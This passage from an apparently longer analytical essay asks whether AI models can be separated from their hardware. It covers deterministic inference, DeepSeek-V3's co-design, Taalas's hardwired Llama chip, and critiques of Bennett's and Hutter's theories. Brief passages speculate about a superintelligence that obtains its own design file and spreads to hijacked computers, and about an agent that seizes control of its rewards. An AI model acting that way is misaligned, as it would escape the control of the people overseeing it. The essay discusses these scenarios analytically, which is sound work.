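The repair made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 55 seconds with the first repaired version. The team then improved one part of it and cut the time to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than with the ordinary software. They had not tried hard to make it fast, so the slowdown will probably shrink. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang,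 a program for running language models, built on this work.

As von Neumann said, round-off error repeats exactly under the same rounding rule, but only if the machine also does the additions in the same order. Unlike analog noise, the differences that result from a changed order have causes that engineers can find and remove, and they don't alter the stored weights. This fix doesn't guarantee identical results across all hardware, however. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may return different values. A model moved to another kind of chip will probably work just as well, but its wording may differ.

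### When two programs run the same model

Small rounding differences can cause more trouble during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and developers score its attempts and adjust its weights to make the successful ones more likely. They often use one program to generate the attempts quickly and another to calculate the adjustments. Both programs use the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

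Many standard methods assume that the model being adjusted is the one that made the attempts. If the generating and training programs give a token different probabilities, developers can correct for this with importance weighting, which multiplies each adjustment by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. If those probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25, the ratio is 1.2, so the token counts for 20 per cent more.

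Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematics problems. In the first, which didn't use the correction, the model's scores collapsed partway through. The second used the correction and went smoothly. The third also went smoothly without the correction, after the researchers made the two programs agree to the last bit.

Three runs of one small model show that moving a model between programs can cause harm even when every weight is copied intact, but they are not enough to tell us how often such collapses happen. Other training methods tolerate more variation, as Google's experiment with two types of chip showed.

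### Which algorithms suit the chips

Hardware also influences which algorithms people develop. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had used backpropagation to train convolutional networks, a design that became standard for recognising images. But neural networks did not take over the field until the 2010s, after researchers started running them on GPUs. Companies had developed these chips for video games, which need the same simple arithmetic for huge numbers of pixels, and neural networks need much the same kind of computation. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network with a billion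 weights, which learned to recognise cats. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained a network of that size on three machines with GPUs.

The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, also benefited from suiting the hardware. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time, which left most of a chip's thousands of cores idle. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, gives this as one of its main advantages.

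Hooker's example of a loser is the capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 as a better way to recognise objects from different angles. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, which designers had optimised for multiplying large matrices.

It is hard to say how much the lottery has mattered, because nobody can rerun the history of AI with different chips. Capsule networks might have failed even on chips that suited them. Still, the effect is probably real, and it gets stronger as designers build chips for the algorithms that already dominate. A researcher whose idea needs a different kind of chip would need tens of millions of dollars, by Hooker's estimate, and two or three years to develop it.

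The lottery weakens separate progress, but it does not make a finished model any harder to copy.

### A model fitted to its chips

Developers now often design a model and choose its hardware settings together, a practice called co-design. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an example. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules.

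DeepSeek's V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token goes to only eight of them, plus one that every token uses. This saves a lot of calculation, but the experts are on different chips, so tokens have to be sent back and forth between them. Chips in the same server could exchange about 160 gigabytes a second, while the links between servers carried only 50. A token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, so DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. The system sends the token once to each server over the slow links, and the fast links then take it to the right chips. The speed of the links therefore helped determine which experts the model learned to use.

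DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits had been usual. These low-precision numbers take up less memory and let the chip do more multiplications a second. The 8-bit format has only three bits for the binary digits after the leading 1, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of an eighth, and 1.3 becomes 1.25. Its largest number is 448 and its smallest above zero is about 0.002.

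This narrow range causes problems when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. Suppose a group of values includes 100 and 0.0001. If the program scales the group so that 100 becomes 448, then 0.0001 becomes 0.000448 and rounds to zero. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups and scaled each group separately, so that one large value could affect only the numbers in its own group.

The H800 also lost precision when it multiplied 8-bit numbers and added up the products, because it kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's program therefore moved the partial total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trial runs with two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of its level with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek asked chip designers to make future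 chips keep more bits of the total and to build in support for scaling by groups.

DeepSeek designed V3's routing rule around one company's cables and parts of its arithmetic around the defects of one chip, but the model can run on other chips. DeepSeek published the weights with a program for converting them to 16 bits, and its instructions also cover chips from AMD and Huawei. Co-design does make the model harder to move. Engineers have to rewrite and tune the code for each new kind of chip, and the model may run less efficiently there, but they don't have to train it again.

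### A model built into a chip

In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, announced a chip called the HC1 that has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits.

To see why anyone would want this, consider how an ordinary chip answers a single user. For every token, it has to bring all the weights from memory to the processor. At two bytes each, Llama's 8 billion weights come to 16 gigabytes. An H200 can move 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most

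4,800 ÷ 16 = 300 tokens a second,

however fast it multiplies. The figure of 230 that heise online gives is not far below this limit. (A GPU can use each delivery of weights for a whole batch of users, which raises its total output but not the speed that each user sees.)

The HC1 doesn't have to fetch its weights because it stores them in mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents the factory fixes by the pattern of metal it lays down. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic says that a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them. Taalas has not revealed how this works, but Bajic describes it as "fully digital". Ordinary rewritable memory next to the ROM holds the conversation so far. Taalas says the chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres,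 close to the largest that a factory can print.

Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the result generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times faster than the best rival, and uses a tenth of the power. heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens a second on the company's public chatbot, so the speed claim seems roughly right.

Some of this comes with a loss of accuracy. The HC1 stores each weight in only three or six bits. Three bits can distinguish eight values. If these were spaced evenly from −0.07 to 0.07, they would be 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.016 would be rounded to 0.01. Six bits allow 64 values, which would be about 0.002 apart over the same range. Bajic acknowledges that the rounded model does somewhat worse than the version that runs on GPUs. Taalas chose this coarse number format, though, and hardwiring doesn't require it. A GPU could run the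 same rounded weights, and Taalas plans to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation.

### How fixed is a hardwired model?

A factory builds a chip layer by layer, printing most layers with their own patterned plates, or masks. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Taalas chip has more than 100 layers, of which only two change from one model to the next. The company can turn a new set of weights into working cards in two months. An executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as a reasonable number of customised chips.

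The owner of a finished chip can still adjust the model a little. The usual way is a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that corrects the output of the original ones. Where a layer would normally turn its input x into Wx, with W standing for a large table of weights, it instead calculates

Wx + B(Ax).

Here A and B are tables much thinner than W. On an HC1, W is in the ROM and nobody can change it, but A and B are in the rewritable memory. One of the tables in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. An adapter that is 16 numbers wide adds 2 × 16 × 4,096, or about 131,000 weights, less than 1 per cent as many. That can be enough to teach a model a new style or a specialised task, but it is unlikely to make an old model much more capable.

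XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* describes another source of flexibility. Instead of the weights themselves, the ROM can contain references to a short list of allowed values, and the chip loads this list when it starts. With 8-bit references, for example, the list has 256 entries. The owner can replace the list, but changing one entry changes every weight that refers to it, so this is a crude way to edit a network. The same analysis suggests that a chip could keep up with a developer's minor updates over a year, but would need replacing when an entirely new model came out.

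The table compares the same model in two forms.

| Property | Llama 3.1 8B on a GPU | Llama 3.1 8B on an HC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple realisability | Holds: many kinds of chip run it | Holds: the circuits carry out the same network, with coarser weights |
| Portability | Holds: the owner loads the file onto another machine | Fails for the etched copy: it goes only where the chip goes |
| Exact copying | Holds: a copy costs a file transfer and time on a free chip | Holds at a higher price: each copy is a new chip from the same masks |
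| Readability | Holds: the owner can read and edit every weight | Half holds: the owner can read the weights in the design file, but can edit only the small changeable parts |
| Separate progress | Mostly holds: a better model can run on an old chip | Fails: a better model needs a new chip |

The etched copy has lost much of the convenience of software, but the model has not, because the etched copy is never the only one. Taalas starts from a file of weights and produces a design file that specifies where the factory should put the metal. Both are ordinary digital data. If every HC1 were destroyed, the company could order more with exactly the same weights, or load the original file onto a GPU the same day.

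This is why a hardwired chip such as the HC1 is very different from an analog chip whose model has been trained to use that chip's quirks, although both join a model to a piece of hardware. The model wired into an HC1 can't be changed after the chip is made, but the manufacturer can use the model's file to make more copies or a corrected version.

Someone who had only the chip would be worse off. Enthusiasts have recovered programs from the mask ROMs of old arcade games by opening the chips and photographing them under a microscope. Reading billions of weights from a modern chip this way would be far harder, because its features are much smaller and Taalas keeps the encoding secret.

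Hardwiring would also affect some predictions about superintelligence more than others. Hanson's argument about wages would still hold, because a factory could still make identical workers quickly. A mind that existed only in etched chips could not spread to hijacked home computers, but one that got hold of its own design file might. Sotala's idea of a mind that tests changes on thousands of copies of itself would fail if every change to the main weights took two months. The obvious way around this is to test changes on programmable chips and hardwire only the best version. Developers already have to do something similar, because the HC1 can run a model but can't train one.

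### Will hardwired models become common?

AMD (2026), one of Nvidia's main rivals, announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. The deal closed on 17 November, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The report gives the price as about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions Taalas has yet to meet. The Next Platform reported that Taalas had 25 employees and had spent only $30 million on research and development.

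The size of the payment suggests AMD takes the technology seriously, but it is weak evidence that leading models will soon run this way. Llama 3.1 8B was already old and small when Taalas etched it. Taalas expected its next chips to hold about 20 billion weights each, so a trillion-weight model would need around 50 of them working together. It planned to have a leading model on its second-generation chips this winter.

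The bigger problem is how quickly models go out of date. A chip that takes two months to make and is used for a year may be running a model that competitors have already surpassed. According to XPU.pub, Taalas's limited flexibility may be enough for devices that rarely need updates, but elsewhere a major customer would have to endorse the approach to overcome scepticism. XPU.pub also notes that AMD has disclosed no firm plans and might reassign the team to other work.

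AMD has said it intends to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. XPU.pub suggests one way to divide the work. A GPU would read the user's prompt, a stage where it can process many tokens at once and developers often want to change their methods. The hardwired chip would then write the answer, a stage where a GPU spends much of its time waiting for weights to load.

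## Can software be called intelligent apart from the machine that runs it?

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues that nobody can say how intelligent a program is by itself, because a program does nothing until a machine interprets it. He concludes that the idea of a software superintelligence is flawed. On his view, it is a mistake to credit Llama's answers to Llama alone, though this seems natural because an engineer can move Llama from a GPU to a chip with the model etched into it and get much the same answers.

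The argument has five steps:

1. Software (f₁) affects the world (f₃) only through an interpreter (f₂), the machine that turns it into behaviour.
2. Success therefore depends on all three, which Bennett writes as f₃(f₂(f₁)).
3. A different interpreter can change the result while the software stays the same, so a claim about f₁ alone is subjective.
4. Leading theories of superintelligence make claims about f₁ alone.
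5. Those theories, and the warnings that rely on them, therefore have no objective basis.

Suppose a program's only output is the number 1. One robot turns left when it receives a 1, and another turns right. In a maze with its exit on the left, only the first robot gets out, although both run the same program.

Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism". Descartes held that mind and body are different substances that interact through the pineal gland in the brain. According to Bennett, AI researchers have replaced the mind with software, the body with hardware, and the gland with a universal machine. He adds that Hinton's "immortal" computations have never existed, because software is only a configuration of hardware.

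The first two steps are hard to dispute. For the third and fourth, Bennett relies mainly on a mathematical result about an imaginary agent called AIXI.

### Simplicity depends on the machine

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of perfect intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long therefore starts with about a thousand times the weight of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. AIXI adjusts the weights as it gains experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the full calculation.

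The weights are a mathematical version of Ockham's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. But simplicity depends on the language of the description. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. A circle of radius 5 is x² + y² = 25 in ordinary coordinates and r = 5 in polar ones. Similarly, one universal machine could have a single instruction for printing the digits of π, while another needs a long program. AIXI's definition therefore has to name a reference machine for measuring program length.

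The choice of universal machine would hardly matter if AIXI only had to predict a sequence. A universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translator. If the translator is 7 bits long, no program needs to be more than 7 bits longer on the new machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that the number of mistakes AIXI's prediction method makes on a computable sequence is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, even over a billion predictions. A predictor sees the true next symbol whatever it guessed, so evidence eventually overcomes a bad starting assumption.

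### An agent too afraid to explore

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter used this to design a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose.

They begin by choosing a policy and imagining a "hell" environment. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments. If the agent ever departs from it, the reward is zero forever. They then choose a small number ε and give hell a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2. As shares of the total, these come to

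1/(1 + ε) for hell and ε/(1 + ε) for the usual mixture.

For ε = 0.01, hell has a share of about 0.990 and the usual mixture about 0.0099. Rewards range from 0 to 1. If the agent departs from the policy, it expects a reward of 0 from hell and at most 1 from the usual mixture, so its overall expected reward is at most about 0.0099. If it obeys, both possibilities give the same reward, so it expects whatever the policy normally earns. It will therefore obey any policy with an expected reward above 0.01.

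More experience does not help, because hell and the usual mixture produce the same observations while the agent obeys, so their relative weights never change. The agent would have to disobey to find out that hell does not exist.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. Obeying earns an average of 1/3, far more than 0.0099, so AIXI keeps giving wrong answers. A coin would do better. (The threat fails if the agent cares only about its next reward.)

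Programs for the ordinary reference machine need only about 7 extra bits on the dogmatic one, according to Leike and Hutter's formula (−log₂ 0.01, rounded up). Those 7 bits would cause a passive predictor to make only a few extra mistakes, but they can stop an acting agent from ever trying anything new.

The result also undermines Legg-Hutter intelligence, which measures intelligence with a single number. That number is the average reward a policy earns across all computable environments, using the same kind of weights as AIXI. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads to either maximum reward forever or none. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on that first action. With another reference machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

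Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but proved that this method cannot produce one. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to choose the standard.

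Extra exploration partly solves the problem, because an agent that sometimes disobeys will discover that nothing terrible happens. But in a real environment some experiments are fatal, and an agent that explores enough to satisfy the mathematical guarantee has to take actions that it expects to turn out very badly. Leike and Hutter say that the problem also affects other agents of AIXI's general type. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to cases where no single environment can reproduce the whole mixture, by giving each environment its own hellish twin with a much larger weight.

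### Is the reference machine the hardware?

Bennett takes this as a lesson about hardware. Few replies to his paper have been published, and unattributed objections below do not come from published sources.

One such objection is that the reference machine is a standard of measurement within AIXI's definition, not the computer that runs AIXI. A programmer who built an approximation of AIXI would have to write the reference machine into the program, which would then choose the same actions on an Nvidia chip as on an AMD chip. In Bennett's notation, the reference machine therefore belongs to f₁. Leike and Hutter proved that bad assumptions can ruin an agent, but they did not prove that moving a program between computers changes how well it performs. Bennett says his three functions are an informal analogy, but he relies on that analogy to connect the theorem to hardware.

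Bennett is right on his simpler point that some interpreters would ruin a program. Llama would produce nonsense on a chip that subtracted whenever it should add. But people can hold the interpreter constant and measure the whole system. For example, anyone can test the claim "This program beats every human at chess on any computer that follows its instruction set." The claim specifies the interpreter, as Bennett's argument requires, but is still mostly about the program, because it covers millions of machines that were not designed for chess.

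Some strange machine could interpret a word processor as a chess champion, but to build it, an engineer would have to put a chess program into the machine. Leike and Hutter's figures show the same pattern. An ordinary universal machine can imitate the dogmatic one, but by their construction the program it needs includes a description of the policy that the agent avoids leaving. So one rough way to divide the credit between software and interpreter is to ask how much information about the task the interpreter already contains. This works badly for very simple policies, such as doing nothing, because they take few bits to describe.

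Philosophers have long argued about an extreme version of the strange machine. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer, 2019) explains the objection that if computing only requires some mapping between physical states and the steps of a program, then buckets of water and possibly even stones run the programs that supposedly explain the mind. Defenders of computational theories usually respond by adding conditions to the mapping. A sensible condition for measuring AI is that people choose the mapping in advance and that it also works for new inputs. An ordinary chip meets this condition, but a bucket of water does not, because someone would have to work out each chess move before finding a ripple to represent it.

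The charge of dualism is also weaker than it sounds, because people can treat software as a useful description of a physical machine without believing in a second kind of substance. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, notes that mechanistic computationalism explicitly rejects a gulf between software and hardware, because it identifies the brain's computation with organised physical mechanisms. In *Intelligence as Computation*, Brock (2024) also criticises a "dualistic shadow" in AI research, but he means the division between brain and body. He points out that even processors are physical and that every form of intelligence has to be physically realised, but he concludes that intelligence is computation, carried out in several ways at once, including digital, analog and mechanical ones.

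Bennett's argument is consistent with all five properties that make up software-hardware separation. A file of weights is a configuration of hardware, but engineers can copy that configuration to other hardware in minutes, so the knowledge stored in it is still "immortal" in Hinton's sense.

### Weak policies

Bennett proposes describing the mind as part of the environment instead of as a program outside it. He starts from possible states of the world and defines a fact as the set of states in which it is true. Any real system can register only some facts, and these form its vocabulary. Bennett calls such a system an abstraction layer and compares it to a window onto part of the world. A laptop or a living body could be an abstraction layer.

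A statement is a set of facts that can all be true together. A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete descriptions of a situation, and the outputs that would complete them correctly. A policy is a statement that limits which outputs the system may choose. The policy is correct if it allows all the task's correct outputs and no others.

Many policies can fit the same examples, so a learner needs some way to choose between them. AIXI gives more weight to short descriptions. Bennett prefers the "weakest" policy, meaning the one that rules out least, under the slogan "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". Suppose a robot has learned from several doors that it should push them. "Push doors" and "push doors and never touch windows" both fit its experience, but the first is weaker because it leaves open what to do about windows.

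He measures a policy's weakness by counting the statements that include it. With a vocabulary of three facts a, b and c that can all be true together, four statements include a: {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. Two of these also include b, so the policy {a} has a weakness of 4 and {a, b} has a weakness of 2.

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) gives "all things are blue crabs" as an example of a statement that is short but not weak, because it rules out nearly everything. Bennett describes weakness as a property of function, since it depends on what a policy permits and not on how the policy is written.

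But weakness also depends on the vocabulary. In the example above, {a} and {b} both have a weakness of 4. Suppose the system gains a sensor for a fourth fact, d, which can be true along with b and c but never with a. The statements {b, d} and {b, c, d} now also include b, so the weakness of {b} rises to 6 while that of {a} stays at 4. Adding a sensor has broken the tie, much as changing the reference machine can alter which of two programs is shorter.

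Bennett could answer that a system's vocabulary is a physical fact about it, not a convention, and that he has a way to compare vocabularies. This seems right. But a computer's instruction set is also a physical fact about it, so by the same reasoning a program's performance on that computer is objective.

### What equal odds for every task assume

Bennett proves that choosing the weakest policy gives a learner its best chance of success on new tasks. He assumes that every possible task is equally likely, arguing that any other distribution would mean the environment favored some goals over others.

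An environment can be impartial without making all tasks equally likely. People often need to add two numbers but almost never need to match a random list of outputs. A uniform distribution over tasks also depends on the system's vocabulary. If a system can register a thousand colours but only two shapes, far more of its possible tasks will be about colour.

The proof may have a deeper problem, because it does not appear to use the paper's own definition of success. Bennett defines a policy as correct when the outputs it allows match the correct outputs exactly. But when he counts the tasks on which a policy succeeds, he seems to require only that the allowed outputs include the correct ones.

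Suppose two policies fit everything seen so far, and a new situation has three possible outputs, x, y and z. The strict policy allows only x, and the weak one allows x or y. Any combination of the three outputs might be correct, including none or all, so there are 2³ = 8 equally likely tasks.

- If the correct outputs only have to be among those allowed, the strict policy succeeds on 2 tasks and the weak one on 4. This matches Bennett's formula, in which the number of successes is 2 to the power of the number of new outputs allowed.
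- If the match has to be exact, each policy succeeds on 1 task in 8.
- If the system picks one allowed output, it is right half the time under either policy, because each output is correct in 4 of the 8 tasks.

The weak policy scores higher only on the first count, which ignores any wrong outputs the policy allows. Under exact matching, policies that fit the known examples always tie. Once the inputs are fixed, exactly one set of correct outputs matches a given policy, so each of these policies matches the same number of larger tasks. This is expected if all tasks are equally likely, since a learner then cannot infer anything about new examples from past ones. A learner can do better than chance only if some tasks are more likely than others.

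Bennett also ran experiments, which did require an exact match. The task was binary addition or multiplication with four bits of input, which gives 16 cases. The program received some of the cases and selected two rules that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. The table shows how often each rule reproduced all 16 cases.

| Cases seen | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
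|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule did better throughout, although the difference for addition with six cases is well within the margin of error. Its success rate was 1.1 to 5 times that of the shortest rule. Bennett's later papers call this a 110 to 500 per cent improvement, but 1.1 times is an improvement of only 10 per cent. The results are evidence that weakness suits small arithmetic problems written in this vocabulary, but we can infer little from them about tasks in general. Bennett accepts that other measures can do better on selected tasks.

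Preferring simplicity also requires an assumption about the world. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that in modern machine learning this preference is a substantive assumption about which models are good. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely, but it also quotes Sterkenburg's defence of Occam's razor, which does not assume the truth is simple.

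*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) suggests why simple rules often work anyway. Engineers design programming languages to express useful things briefly, and natural selection favours bodies that can do many things with limited resources. Widely useful policies therefore tend to have short forms. This is plausible, and it makes the dogmatic prior less worrying in practice, because developers can avoid building an odd measure of simplicity into an agent and can test the agent before relying on it.

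### An upper bound that nobody can reach

Bennett's upper bound on intelligence combines the vocabulary that leaves the most room for weak policies on a given task with the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. He measures this room by subtracting the number of correct outputs from the weakness of the weakest correct policy. The room is greatest when the vocabulary contains every possible fact.

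No real system can have such a vocabulary. Bennett says that physical systems are finite, and that even a large finite vocabulary could make tasks too hard to compute. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, "will be safer, but more limited, than has been theorised".

The second half of this is true if the comparison is with AIXI, but AIXI was already impossible to build. We cannot infer from that comparison how AI will compare with people. Brains are finite too, so the same bound applies to them, and Bennett does not estimate how close either brains or machines can get to it. The speed of light limits both runners and aircraft, yet aircraft are much faster. None of the advantages on Bostrom's list, such as faster signals, requires AIXI to be optimal.

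The claim about safety has even less support. Bennett says that existing research on the risks of AGI is based on computational dualism, and cites a paper on advanced agents that interfere with how they receive rewards. But an agent could seize control of its rewards without perfect intelligence if it were more capable than the people trying to stop it. Limits on hardware might make AI safer if they slowed its improvement enough for people to respond, but that depends on how tight the limits are, and Bennett gives no figures.

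In a later, more practical paper, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Bennett defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, and expects it to combine several existing approaches. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. This definition compares whole systems, so researchers could apply it to a program running on a particular computer.

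The same paper argues that living things adapt well because they delegate control to lower levels, and that machines would use less data and energy if their hardware adapted as well as their software. Bennett compares this to writing a program in C, which gives programmers close control of the machine, instead of in Python. Engineers can test this claim by building such machines, whatever they think about dualism. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) uses the theory to define a basic self as the weakest signature with which a system can distinguish changes it caused from other changes.

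### Does a learner need more data on another machine?

If hardware were essential to intelligence in the way Bennett suggests, moving a learner to another machine might change what it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, as part of a theory of agents that modify themselves. Their agents can change five things, including the "substrate", the kind of machine that carries out the learning.

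A standard definition of learnability is PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". A family of rules is learnable in this sense if some finite number of examples is enough to get within a chosen error of the best rule in the family, with a chosen probability. That number may depend on the error and the probability, but it must be enough however the examples are distributed.

A threshold rule labels every whole number at or above some threshold "yes" and the rest "no". A learner can guess that the threshold is the smallest number it has seen labelled "yes". It then errs only on numbers between the true threshold and its guess. The probability that its error exceeds 5 per cent after m examples is at most 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5 per cent when m reaches 59.

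Wang and colleagues prove that if one machine can learn a problem, any equally universal machine can learn it from the same number of examples, up to constant factors. In the proof, the second machine simulates the first, so it produces the same rule from the same examples. For instance, if 59 examples are enough on a laptop, they are also enough on Babbage's much slower engine.

Wang and colleagues' theorem is consistent with Leike and Hutter's because Wang and colleagues change only the machine that carries out the learner's specification, while Leike and Hutter change the reference machine, and with it the agent's starting assumptions. Bennett seems to treat these as the same change.

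Wang and colleagues show that even a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer would not change learnability unless it gave the learner new rules to choose from.

A less powerful machine can make learning impossible. Suppose a learner's entire memory has only 256 possible states. It can finish training with one of at most 256 guesses, but there are infinitely many thresholds. Suppose also that the true threshold is 1,000 and the learner can't represent it. If half the examples are 999 and half are 1,000, any other threshold will be wrong half the time, however many examples the learner sees. Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of limit makes even thresholds unlearnable, though they are one of the easiest families to learn on a universal machine.

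No real computer can learn every possible threshold, because its memory is finite. This hardly matters in practice, since 64 bits can store any of 18 billion billion thresholds. The theorem is a useful warning about machines whose memory is small for their task, but it does not show that ordinary computers are poor learners.

The theorems assume that examples are independent draws from a source that never changes, and that the agent modifies only one part of itself at a time. An agent that acts usually breaks the first assumption, because its choices affect what it sees next. The simulation argument should still work, but only if the environment does not change before the slower machine responds. Two machines that give the same output for every input will then act in the same way.

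The theory leaves out running time, which matters in many real tasks. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 3 metres while a fast computer takes a tenth of a second to decide to brake, and 30 metres while a slow one takes a full second. Even if both computers run the same program, only the fast one drives safely.

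## Can the brain's kind of intelligence be moved to another material?

The human brain is the one known general intelligence that nobody built as software. Animals cannot copy their memories into one another, so nothing in evolution kept a brain's skills separate from its tissue. If those skills depend on living matter, engineers may never be able to move them to a computer. (Whether a machine with the same skills would also be conscious is a separate question.)

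### Hungry octopuses and square pegs

In "Psychological Predicates" (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam applied multiple realisability to minds. He argued against the view that each mental state is one particular physical and chemical state of the brain. A mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but their brains evolved separately and are probably in quite different physical states when the animals are hungry. Putnam proposed that hunger is a functional state, defined by what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it affects other states.

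Putnam later used a board with two holes to explain why material often doesn't matter. A square peg 15/16 of an inch wide goes through a square hole one inch across but not a round hole of the same width, because the peg measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner. This explanation needs no facts about atoms and works for wood or steel, but not for butter, because the peg has to be rigid.

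So a function always puts some requirements on the material, and the dispute about brains is over how many. Octopuses don't settle the dispute, because their brains also consist of neurons. They are evidence that different arrangements of similar cells can do the same job, which is a weaker claim than the one about silicon.

### Where the details stop mattering

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out what engineers would need to scan a brain and run it as software. Their plan assumes what they call scale separation, which means that behaviour above some level of detail does not depend on the details below it. A computer has this property, since anyone who knows its bits can predict its next step without tracking the electric currents. So does a laser, whose beam physicists can predict without following each atom. A turbulent fluid lacks this property because small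 eddies keep changing the large ones.

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain. Level 4 covers spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, and the state of the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels and voltages within each cell, level 6 adds chemical concentrations, and level 11 is quantum mechanics. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most experts guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about less detailed models, and two thought that early emulations might need the arrangement of protein complexes, at levels 8 and 9. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no level is enough.

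Very small events can affect behaviour. Stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision, and even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow quickly. An error of one part in a billion reaches full size after 30 doublings, so no emulation could follow a chaotic brain exactly for long.

But a brain is noisy, and would not repeat itself exactly either. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original brain might have done. This seems the right standard for ability, because a person's train of thought can vary slightly without any loss of skill.

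### How far down does function go?

The philosopher Rosa Cao argues in "Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism" (2022) that Putnam's view is a worse bet than it once seemed. Her case runs roughly as follows:

1. A part can replace a neuron only if it does everything the neuron does that matters to the brain's function.
2. Neurons do far more than pass on spikes. They also respond to many chemicals, release others, and change their structure.
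3. Few materials could do all of this.
4. The brain's functions therefore probably have few possible realisers, and these would have to be much like living tissue.

One difficulty in moving the brain's kind of intelligence to another material is that some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, affects nearby neurons and widens blood vessels. A silicon neuron in a living brain might have to release it too.

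This argument is strong against replacing neurons one at a time but weaker against simulating the whole brain, because simulated neurons don't need real gas, only numbers for its concentration at each point. Cao could answer that these numbers don't do what the gas does. That may matter for whether the simulation has the same mental states, but its ability depends only on its outputs.

The simulation could still need an unmanageable number of variables, but in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Koene doubts that anyone will have to map every protein in a brain. Researchers would instead study the molecules closely in representative samples and learn to infer a cell's behaviour from things that are easier to measure.

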